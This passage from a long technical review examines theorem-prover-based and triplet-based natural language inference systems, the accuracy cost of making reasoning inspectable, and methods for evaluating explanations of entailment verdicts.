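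On FOLIO, LINC with GPT-4 scored 72.5% and chain-of-thought 75.3%, a difference that could be chance. This seems to conflict with Logic-LM's eight-point advantage on the same dataset. But Olausson and colleagues also gave chain-of-thought ten attempts and a vote, and they removed 22 of the 204 problems because of errors. Whether a prover helps on more naturally worded problems may therefore depend on how strong the method it is compared with is.

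When LINC answered "true" or "false" on FOLIO, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought, but it found only 60% of the true and false conclusions, compared with 75%. Translation into logic usually loses information instead of inventing it, and the prover returns "uncertain" when a fact it needs is missing. For example, one set of premises included that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The model never wrote person(Harry), so the prover couldn't conclude that Harry gained knowledge. In another problem, the model turned a description of a politician into the single symbol NaziGermanPolitician, so the prover couldn't derive that he was German.

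A user can find both faults by reading the formulas, but the vote makes the verdict harder to explain. Several translations may support the winning verdict for different reasons, and the proof a user reads shows only one of those reasons.

### Repairing an explanation until the proof works

A prover can also check a written explanation. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) call an explanation valid if the premise and the explanation together entail the hypothesis. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, starts from human-written explanations for e-SNLI and two sets of science questions, QASC and WorldTree.

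In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a smiling woman playing the violin in front of a turquoise background, and the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument". The explanation is that a violin is an instrument. Explanation-Refiner processes such a pair as follows:

1. A language model translates the premise and hypothesis into a theorem and the explanation into an axiom, here ∀x (violin(x) → instrument(x)).
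2. Isabelle, a proof assistant, looks for errors in the formulas, and the model corrects them.
3. The model sketches a proof in English, then writes it out formally.
4. Isabelle checks each step. If one fails, the model receives that step and the error message, and revises the explanation.
5. The process repeats until the proof works or ten rounds have passed.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues improved the design in their Faithful-Refiner system (*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, 2025). The model now identifies the subject, verb and object of each sentence before translating it, and receives more precise feedback about failed steps. The table shows the share of each dataset's 100 explanations that passed before and after revision.

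| System and language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

Many human explanations failed at first because of errors in the formulas, so the low starting figures don't mean that most of the explanations were bad. Translation also made a large difference to the final figures. Explanation-Refiner repaired only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations when Llama 2 did every step, but 65% when GPT-4 did the translation instead. WorldTree is the hardest dataset because its explanations can run to 16 sentences, and one bad formula can block the proof.

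A successful repair shows that the hypothesis follows from the premise and the new explanation, but the model can ensure this by adding whatever is missing. For example, the premise might be "A woman is walking" and the hypothesis "A woman is walking to work". If the model adds "Every woman who is walking is going to work", Isabelle will accept the proof, although the correct label is neutral. The science questions came with their correct answers, so the results on them don't show how often the system would justify a wrong answer.

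Human checkers found no false statements in the repaired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explanations for e-SNLI or WorldTree, but they found false statements in about 2% of the explanations for QASC. Most were overgeneralisations, such as a claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes.

A repaired explanation also doesn't show why a neural classifier assigned its label. It would be faithful only if the prover had assigned the label.

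### Errors that the prover can't detect

A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas. The formulas may still misrepresent the sentences, and the axioms may be false. Faithful-Refiner includes several checks for these problems, but each catches only some of them.

To find contradictory axioms, the system replaces the conclusion with "False" and has the prover try to derive it. A proof means there is a contradiction among the axioms and the premise, so the model has to revise them. This check would catch the confusion about fans, but not a false axiom that contradicts nothing else.

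A further check uses a language model to judge whether words such as "all" and "some" fit the facts about the world, so that "all animals are mammals" doesn't become an axiom. Removing this check raised the share of explanations that passed with DeepSeek-V3 from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% on QASC. But in samples checked by hand, errors in these words also rose, from 10% to 16% on e-SNLI and from 25% to 35% on QASC. Isabelle can't detect such errors, and a false generalisation can make a proof easier, so the number of completed proofs is a poor measure of translation quality.

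The researchers also used a rule-based program to turn the formulas back into English, then measured how similar the vectors of the result and the original sentence were. On e-SNLI, the average similarity was 0.79 for Faithful-Refiner and 0.67 for Explanation-Refiner. The score should fall when content is invented or missing, but it may stay high when a statement is reversed. For example, "All animals are mammals" and "All mammals are animals" contain the same words, so their vectors could be very similar.

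In an e-SNLI example from the 2025 work, the premise describes a man and a woman on a park bench with newlyweds behind them, and the hypothesis is "People outside". The explanation, "A man and woman are at the park", became an axiom that some man and some woman are at some park. Isabelle rejected the proof because no axiom connected being at a park with being outside.

Suppose the model repaired it by adding that men are people and that anyone at a park is outside. The proof would then succeed without the premise, because the axioms alone imply that someone is outside. The same explanation would support "People outside" for any premise, even one about a family eating dinner in their kitchen. The axioms don't contradict one another, so the test for "False" would miss the fault. A developer could catch it by checking whether the prover can derive the hypothesis without the premise.

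Other researchers try to prevent or measure translation errors:

- *Divide and Translate* (2024) has a language model break a sentence into parts and work out how they depend on one another. It then builds the sentence up again from those parts, so that the model doesn't have to translate it all at once.
- *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) judges translations by whether a prover reaches the correct label with them. Two errors can cancel out in such a test. If a program translates "every" as "some" in both "Every woman is walking" and "Every woman is moving", the prover still correctly finds an entailment.
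- *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) includes a test in which a model picks, from several rephrasings of a sentence, the one that best keeps its logical meaning.
- *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecks the reference formulas in two datasets, using a language model to direct people to the doubtful ones. Its verdicts are "yes", "no" and a question mark, which covers sentences with more than one reading.

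A formula can pass that last check and still omit part of the sentence's meaning, because the instructions allow the best approximation available with the symbols provided. A prover using the formula could then miss an entailment that depends on the omitted part.

### Going back to translation by rule

With handwritten templates, a developer can trace a wrong formula to the parse or template that produced it, and correcting a template fixes every later sentence that uses it. When a language model writes the formulas, the developer can't trace errors this way, so the translation becomes a black box even though the proof is transparent. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) adapts the grammar-based methods of ccg2lambda to text written by language models, using the formulas to represent how the text's meaning is put together.

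In *Verified Language Processing with Hybrid Explainability*, Fox, Bergami and Morgan (2025) also use rules to rewrite sentences as logical formulas. Their system combines graphs with Montague grammar, which builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. It then classifies one text as implying another (entailment), inconsistent with it (contradiction) or indifferent to it (neutral). The formulas are meant to be readable by both people and programs.

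Fox and colleagues tested the system on three small datasets of their own, one each on sentences with equivalent structures, logical connectives such as "and" and "or", and reasoning about space and time. The system outperformed language models pre-trained to detect entailment, and they conclude that training on large collections of text doesn't easily produce a general understanding of language.

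The results are too preliminary to support such a broad conclusion. Fox and colleagues chose sentences that test the abilities they designed their system to have, while the language models had been trained on other kinds of data. Nutcracker already returned separate results for entailment, contradiction and hypotheses that add new information, although Fox and colleagues believe their approach is the first to distinguish all three relations in text classification. A test on SNLI would show whether their rules can handle sentences that other people wrote freely.

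## How much accuracy does inspectable reasoning cost?

Most inspectable systems score below the best neural networks on the same tests. This suggests that readable steps reduce accuracy, but the systems compared usually differ in many other ways too. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. A September 2026 study measured the loss for one design by training the same network on sentences and on readable graphs of those sentences.

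### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. For example, on data from one Florida county, a model made of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict reoffending.

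Readable models can also become more accurate because people can find their faults. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

Rudin argues from theory that many different models often fit a limited dataset almost equally well. The larger this group, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a readable model. Entailment seems to have a large Rashomon set, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT classifiers scored nearly the same on MultiNLI but behaved very differently on HANS. However, all 100 were black boxes, so they don't show that a readable model with the same score exists.

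The opposing view is that language is too varied for any structure people design. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but eventually holds them back, while general methods keep improving with more computation. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods overtook systems with built-in knowledge of words and phonemes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Pereira, 2009) similarly urges researchers to accept complexity and rely on data instead of seeking elegant theories.

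Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, and a sentence has to be converted into that form first. If the claim holds for entailment, inspectable reasoning should lose little accuracy when the conversion keeps everything that affects the label. The loss should also shrink as developers read the converted sentences and correct the faults they find. If Sutton is right, the loss should be larger on more varied text, because a fixed set of relations will always leave something out.

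Evidence from other fields doesn't settle whether inspectable reasoning reduces accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites one study that found a limited loss of accuracy on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and another that found no direct trade-off in public policy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the existence of a trade-off contentious.

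### What a fair comparison requires

The price of interpretability is the accuracy a model loses when it must decide from an inspectable structure instead of the text:

price = accuracy with text − accuracy with the structure

To measure how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning inspectable, researchers need to compare inspectable and ordinary classifiers that use the same pre-trained network, training pairs and training budget. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, which would exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Comparing an inspectable system with an old neural network can make the loss look too small. For example, NeuralLog beats BERT on SICK but doesn't beat the newer RoBERTa.

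Torres-Moreno and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and inspectable reasoning isn't inherent in entailment, but their system, SLITE, comes close to RoBERTa's accuracy only when the test leaves out SICK's neutral pairs.

Each model being compared also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation was only 0.16 points on QNLI, a question-answering task recast as entailment, but 18.22 points on one version of RTE, where accuracy averaged 69.6%. A spread that large suggests that some runs failed to learn the task at all. With that much variation, comparing a single run of each model could greatly overstate or understate the accuracy lost by making the reasoning inspectable.

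Even less extreme variation can exceed the usual margin of error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of 1,000 test questions gave a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way, and changing only the training seed moved the score by roughly twice as much.

Finally, the comparison needs a test set from outside SNLI. Both versions could learn the same annotation artefacts from SNLI, and the difference between their SNLI scores would then show little about how much accuracy is lost by inferring from a readable structure.

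### A classifier that receives only triplets

Boufouss and colleagues built a system that meets some of these requirements. Its classifier never receives the sentences, only short statements called triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In their example, the premise is "Two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches", and the hypothesis is "The children are outdoors". The system works in four steps:

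1. A splitting program turns the premise into three atomic propositions: two young girls are playing soccer, the girls are in a park, and their coach watches them. The hypothesis is already a single proposition.
2. Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, converts each proposition into triplets. It can use only 28 relations, all from ConceptNet.
3. A program searches ConceptNet for links of one or two steps between things mentioned only in the premise and things mentioned only in the hypothesis. It also adds up to five other facts about each thing.
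4. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, receives all the triplets as text and chooses the label.

The table shows the 12 triplets in the example and what each one means.

| Source | Triplet | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | girl IsA child | Girls are children |
| ConceptNet | park AtLocation outdoors | Parks are outdoors |
| ConceptNet | soccer AtLocation park | People play soccer in parks |
| Premise | girl HasProperty two | There are two girls |
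| Premise | girl HasProperty young | The girls are young |
| Premise | girl CapableOf play | The girls are playing |
| Premise | soccer ReceivesAction play | The game is soccer |
| Premise | play AtLocation park | The game is in a park |
| Premise | coach CapableOf watch | The coach is watching |
| Premise | girl ReceivesAction watch | Someone is watching the girls |
| Premise | girl HasA coach | The girls have a coach |
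| Hypothesis | child AtLocation outdoors | The children are outdoors |

CapableOf means that the subject performs the action, and ReceivesAction identifies who or what the action affects. "The doctor visited the lawyer" gives "doctor CapableOf visit" and "lawyer ReceivesAction visit", while "The lawyer visited the doctor" swaps the two nouns. The triplets therefore preserve the distinction between who acts and who is affected, which many BERT classifiers missed on HANS. Active and passive versions of a sentence produce the same triplets, and negation has its own relations, such as NotCapableOf.

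The classifier labels the soccer pair as entailment. To audit this label, a person checks that each proposition follows from its sentence, that each triplet follows from its proposition, and that the linking facts from ConceptNet justify the inference. If they find a mistake, they can correct that line and rerun the classifier.

The example doesn't quite pass this audit, because "Play AtLocation park" follows from the original sentence but not from any single proposition. One proposition mentions playing and another mentions the park. The example is also weak evidence of how well the language model handles new sentences, because the model's instructions include the triplets for an almost identical sentence, "Two young girls are playing soccer in the park."

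### Two points on captions, nine to fourteen on harder passages

Boufouss and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on the original sentences. The table compares the two versions.

| Test set | Text | Triplets | Price in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 |

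The results are consistent with both sides of the debate. Inspectable reasoning reduces accuracy only slightly on SNLI, whose photo captions describe visible events in plain words, but much more on ANLI, whose passages are longer and more varied.

The text version has less accuracy to lose in ANLI's third round because it is closer to the 33% expected from guessing, so the smaller loss in that round doesn't mean that triplets work better there. As a share of the text version's advantage over guessing, the loss is about 37%, 46% and 41% in the three rounds, compared with 3% on SNLI.

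It is uncertain exactly how much accuracy drops on SNLI when triplets replace text. The triplet figure is the average of three runs, which scored 89.2%, 89.4% and 90.4%, but the text figure comes from only one run. Two of the triplet runs also stopped before training was complete. For these reasons, Boufouss and colleagues treat the drop of roughly two points as an upper bound. But the true drop could be larger if the single text run was unusually poor.

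Each version had only one run on ANLI, so seed effects could change the size of the gap by several points, though they are unlikely to explain all of it. Training the triplet version on ANLI without mixing in SNLI pairs gives accuracy gaps of 12.8, 9.2 and 10.4 points.

The study doesn't compare the two versions on an unfamiliar test set either. The triplet version trained on SNLI scored between 28.5% and 33.0% on ANLI, no better than guessing, but Boufouss and colleagues don't report the same test for the text version. The ANLI figures in the table are for versions that had trained on ANLI. Testing both versions on HANS would show whether keeping track of who did what makes the triplet version more robust.

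The same study shows how misleading comparisons across papers can be. The table compares the triplet version trained only on ANLI with three text classifiers.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.6% | 48.0% | 44.9% |
| RoBERTa-large, published scores | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained by Boufouss and colleagues | 58.0% | 35.9% | 35.7% |
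| Text, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70.4% | 57.2% | 55.3% |

In the second round, triplets appear to lower the score by about one point compared with the published RoBERTa, raise it by 12 points compared with the RoBERTa that Boufouss and colleagues trained, and lower it by nine points compared with the same backbone using text. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the triplets.

Boufouss and colleagues emphasise that their system matches the published RoBERTa in the last two rounds. But RoBERTa did almost as well in the third round when it wasn't given the premises, so matching it there is weak evidence that their system is doing inference.

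### What the triplets leave out

No classifier can recover a distinction that the triplets have lost. Boufouss and colleagues report that their triplets don't distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953". A premise that a factory has operated since 1953 entails that it operated in 1960, but a premise that it operated in 1953 doesn't. If everything else is the same, the classifier must give both cases the same label and get one of them wrong.

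They blame the relations because a single one, HasContext, covers every kind of date. But one example in their instructions keeps the distinction by writing the object as "since_1953". A later clean-up step removes function words, which would include "since". Some of the loss may therefore come from a rule that a developer could easily change, as we would expect from Rudin's argument.

Fixing other losses would require new relations, because none of the 28 can express comparisons such as "taller than", or quantities such as "most of" and "at least three". The triplets also don't separate what is believed or possible from what is true, so "The woman may be walking" can produce the same triplet as "The woman is walking". Long premises lose further details because the language model can write at most eight triplets for each proposition.

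The triplets can also fail to record which participants belong to which event. Under the system's rules, "A man kicks a ball and a boy kicks a can" gives four triplets: the man and the boy are each CapableOf "kick", and the ball and the can are each linked to "kick" by ReceivesAction. The same four triplets would result if the man kicked the can and the boy kicked the ball, so only their order in the list could distinguish the two sentences. Theorem provers avoid this problem by using formulas that give each kick its own variable.

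### Would more data close the gap?

Because the triplet version's backbone learned from ordinary text, Boufouss and colleagues tested whether the model needed more training. They added about 600,000 pairs from MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset, but accuracy on ANLI rose by an average of only 0.6 points. They conclude that the problem is the representation, not a shortage of data.

The factory example supports this conclusion, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Boufouss and colleagues gave the extra pairs only to the triplet version, so the text version might have gained just as little. The new pairs also weren't written to fool a classifier, as ANLI's were, and more pairs like ANLI's could have helped more. Some of the loss may come from mistakes in splitting sentences and extracting triplets, which they haven't measured separately. Better programs could reduce these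 mistakes without any new relations.

They also tested only one size of classifier. Sutton's argument suggests that the loss of accuracy would grow with size, because a larger network could learn more from the text but couldn't recover what the triplets leave out. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found no such growth in a different kind of system. At the company Guide Labs, they trained language models to route information through more than 33,000 named concepts. This constraint reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of computing power.

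Guide Labs' largest model, with 8 billion weights, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. However, Guide Labs was testing its own approach, and its models can also pass information through channels without named concepts. The triplet classifier has no such channel, so it could still lose more accuracy as it gets larger.

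### Does the classifier use the facts it displays?

In the soccer example, the triplets from the two texts don't connect "girl" with "child" or "park" with "outdoors". Boufouss and colleagues say the ConceptNet facts justify the entailment. But when they retrained the classifier without any of these facts, its SNLI accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 89.2% with them. Each figure comes from one run, so the small difference means little, but the classifier evidently didn't need the facts to reach this accuracy.

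The classifier had probably learned that girls are children and parks are outdoors before it was trained on entailment. Boufouss and colleagues argue that none of its ability comes from this earlier training, because it performed no better than guessing before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning could have taught it to apply knowledge it already had. Elsewhere, they say that the classifier can use what it has learned about the names of the relations. Training the classifier from random weights would be a better test of their claim.

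An auditor who approves "girl IsA child" may therefore be approving a fact that had no effect on the label. A developer could check by deleting that line, or replacing it with a false one, and seeing whether the label changes. Removing the facts might have a larger effect on ANLI, where the hypotheses share fewer words with the premises, but Boufouss and colleagues tested this only on SNLI.

The triplets can also preserve annotation artefacts. "A man is sleeping" becomes "man CapableOf sleep", so the classifier could still treat "sleep" as a sign of contradiction without using the premise. Boufouss and colleagues don't report a test on the hypothesis's triplets alone, which would show how much of the 89.7% such clues could explain.

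The audit covers the classifier's input, but the classifier is still a neural network. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish interpretable representations from interpretable functions. A model has an interpretable representation if it decides only from units that people can understand, and an interpretable function if people can follow how it gets from its units to the label. The triplet classifier has only an interpretable representation. SLITE comes closer to having only an interpretable function, since its formula is simple but many of its features are hard to interpret.

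Replacing the neural classifier with a simple formula would make the decision readable but would probably lower accuracy further. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. A formula that only adds up weighted concepts can't represent this rule, so it would make mistakes even if it received the right concepts.

### Giving the classifier the text as well

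Adding the triplets to the text raised the classifier's SNLI accuracy from 91.6% to 92.1%. Boufouss and colleagues conclude that the two inputs are complementary. The gain is about 50 more correct answers on a test of nearly 10,000 pairs. It comes from a single run of each version, and the three triplet runs differed from one another by more than 0.5 percentage points.

This version also no longer guarantees that the verdict depends only on the triplets. The classifier could base its verdict on the text alone, and the list of triplets shown to the user would then be a post-hoc explanation.

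Debot and Marra call an extra input like this a sidechannel. They measure a model's reliance on it by replacing it with information unrelated to the current input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. For entailment, a developer could keep a pair's triplets but replace its text with text from other pairs. If the label often changed, the triplets alone wouldn't explain it.

In experiments on images, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the sidechannel, even when the readable concepts contained all the information needed. Penalising this reliance during training reduced it, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In judging whether a face looked young, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Nobody has yet shown that the same method works for text and triplets.

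A developer could instead keep the classifiers separate, use the triplet version's verdict, and send a pair to a person when the text version disagrees. Every automatic verdict would then still be based only on the triplets.

### When is the cost worth paying?

A less accurate classifier can still lead to better decisions if people use its explanations to catch mistakes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 people. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent with help from a model that was 80% accurate. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw which of six features, such as time pressure, it had detected.

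When the model was wrong, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict. Across all emails, however, the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that such models help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the features, and adjust them to see how the verdict changes.

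Suppose reviewers of entailment verdicts corrected mistakes at the same rates and left correct verdicts alone. Per 1,000 SNLI pairs, the text version makes about 84 errors and the triplet version 103. After review, about 38 and 33 would remain, so the triplet version would end up slightly more accurate. In ANLI's first round, about 133 and 139 would remain, so the text version would still be slightly more accurate.

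These rates may be too optimistic for triplets. Bogani and colleagues showed people only six features, but Boufouss and colleagues' system can add up to 80 ConceptNet facts to each pair. A reviewer would also have to learn that "woman CapableOf walk" means she is walking, not that she is able to walk. If nobody will read the triplets, as when a program filters millions of search results, the text version is better.

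Rudin's stricter rule, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains it, is that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. For entailment, that report would need to cover the kind of text the system will judge, because an interpretable model that loses two points of accuracy on photo captions may lose a very different amount on contracts.

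Law and medicine have some of the strongest reasons to require an audit, but they often depend on words that these triplets omit. A tenant who may keep a dog under a lease doesn't necessarily have one, and a patient who has taken a drug since March may need different treatment from one who took it in March. Before using triplets in these fields, a developer would need to represent permission and duration, then measure the loss of accuracy again on leases or patient records.

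## How can anyone tell whether an explanation of an entailment verdict is good?

Giving up accuracy for explanations makes little sense unless the explanations are good. People can rate the explanations, as they did in the third RTE challenge in 2007. Other tests compare an explanation with the reasons people give, measure whether it helps someone predict the system's verdicts, or check what happens when someone corrects it.

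### What the judges of the third RTE challenge disliked

The challenge had an optional task in which systems justified their answers. Its organisers wrote, on a page hosted by Stanford, that users are unlikely to trust a system that gives no explanation. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) describes how six judges rated the explanations from six submissions on the same 100 pairs. They scored how understandable each explanation was from 1 to 5. If it got at least 3, they also scored its correctness, which in practice meant how convincing they found it.

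For one pair, the premise was "Muybridge had earlier developed an invention he called the Zoopraxiscope", and the hypothesis was that Muybridge invented the Zoopraxiscope. All six submissions correctly answered that the premise entails the hypothesis. The table paraphrases three of their explanations and lists the judges' scores, with the judges always in the same order.

| Explanation | Understandable | Correct |
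|---|---|---|
| Both texts relate the two names, and "invention" resembles "invented" | 4, 4, 5, 4, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 1, 4, 2 |
| The words match well, allowing for "polarity and embedded contexts" | 3, 4, 4, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 4, –, –, – |
| Whoever develops a thing manufactures it, and "manufacture" means roughly "invent" | 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | –, 1, 3, 1, –, – |

The judges wanted short, specific explanations in fluent English. They considered phrases such as "there is a relation between" worse than useless because they don't identify the relation. They also disliked chatty templates, repetition of the two texts, and technical terms such as "hyponym". Scores computed from WordNet meant nothing to them, and SLITE's feature values would probably get the same reaction. Judges with mathematical training often preferred mathematical notation, while those with little strongly disliked it.

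These ratings are useful for improving presentation, but they don't measure faithfulness. The submission with the highest average scores included some explanations that its developers had edited by hand without changing the system's answers. The explanation about manufacturing deserved low marks as an argument, but if the system really used that rule, the explanation correctly exposed a fault.

Voorhees concluded that it was too early to score explanations numerically. The judges disagreed on how to rank the submissions, and many of the facts in the explanations, such as that a niece is a relative, were too obvious for any user to need. Voorhees recommended designing the next evaluation around a real task.

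### People disagree about labels and reasons

Comparing a system's explanation with a human one assumes that people agree on the answer. In the RTE challenge, two annotators choosing among three labels agreed on only 83% of the pairs. Some of their disagreements were reasonable, such as whether Hollywood counts as Los Angeles.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is just noise. They asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true, and kept 496 pairs from five datasets. If the differences were noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. They fitted one statistical model with a single cluster and another that could use several, then tested both on ten ratings held back from each pair.

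The flexible model found a substantial second cluster of ratings for 20% of the pairs. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the held-back ratings better, so the extra clusters reflected real differences of opinion. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Giving people a whole paragraph instead of a sentence didn't reduce disagreement, but they may have rated the longer texts less carefully because those demand more attention.

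*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. The pairs were chosen because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs.

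In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, so that became the official label. Of the 100 new votes, 93 were for neutral and 7 for entailment. Since e-SNLI's workers explained the official labels, a reference explanation for this pair would have to argue that anyone wearing headphones is listening to music. A system that answered neutral and explained that the headphones might be silent would match that reference poorly, even though most people would agree with the system.

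People also give different reasons for the same label. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations into eight kinds, including those based on word meaning, missing information and world knowledge. It examines 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each with three human explanations. The three explanations include more than one kind of reason for 61% of all the pairs and 78% of the entailment pairs.

In one example, the premise describes a person working outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One explanation was "With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts". Another was "A person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside", which assumes the hypothesis instead of supporting it. If that were the only reference explanation, a system would score higher for repeating the mistake than for giving a sound reason in other words.

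*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which people explained labels they had chosen themselves. Even when all four annotators chose the same label, pairs of their explanations were of the same kind only 62% of the time in one dataset and 76% in the other.

People can also give the same kind of reason for different verdicts. In one example, the premise was about an author's hunches on what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis was that the hunches weren't realistic. Two people reasoned that the premise doesn't settle whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. Comparing a system's explanation with several reference explanations would be fairer than using only one, but it would still measure only whether the system's reasons resemble people's.

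### Do explanations help people predict a system?

Mayne and colleagues measured how well explanations helped other language models predict a model's answers. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) names two properties of a good explanation, generality and precision. An explanation is general if it lets people predict the model's answers to many other inputs, and precise if those predictions are correct. For example, the explanation "a violin is an instrument" lets a reader predict verdicts on other sentences about violins but not on sentences about drums.

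Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods with 32 students who had studied computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study shows how to isolate the effect of an explanation, although neither task involved entailment.

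In the first of two tests, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then saw explanations for the original 16 examples and predicted the same new outputs again. In the second test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs so that students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer.

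Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for film reviews and 71% of those for income. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Similar known example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Changes that would reverse the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
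| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's gain on income was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the 2,166 responses by type of test, showing a similar known example significantly improved predictions about edited inputs, by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The confidence intervals are also too wide to rule out useful gains from the other methods.

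For a positive review that called a film "bittersweet", Anchors gave that single word as the condition for the model's output. The explanation failed when an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", because it gave no information about what the model would do without the original word.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Asking users whether an explanation is helpful may therefore not show whether it helps them. Results from other studies are mixed. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites one in which highlighting parts of images didn't help people predict a question-answering model's behavior, and another in which some highlighted words did help.

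### Predicting entailment verdicts

Written explanations of entailment create a further problem because their wording often gives away the label, as "X implies Y" does. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They trained a T5 network to act as the reader and counted an explanation as leaking if T5 could predict the label from it alone. The gain for each pair is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is

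LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

About 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leaked the label. The formula stops these explanations from dominating the score, but it also makes half the score depend on the remaining 3%.

Human explanations improved T5's predictions of people's labels by 4.3 points (±2.0). The gain was 6.7 points (±4.5) for a system that, like NILE, wrote an explanation for each possible label. Another system, which wrote explanations without using its own label, scored −15.8 because its explanations often misled T5 when they didn't reveal the label.

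BLEU, the usual measure of similarity to human explanations, counts shared words and phrases. This misleading system scored 19.5 on BLEU, and a related system with a LAS of 4.3 scored 19.4. BLEU therefore did not reflect a large difference in how useful the explanations were to T5.

Three of the researchers then acted as readers for 600 items, drawn from SNLI and a set of common-sense questions. The explanation had helped T5 on 159 of these items, but it helped the researchers on only 50 of the 159. On most of the others, it didn't change whether they predicted correctly, often because they could already do so without it.

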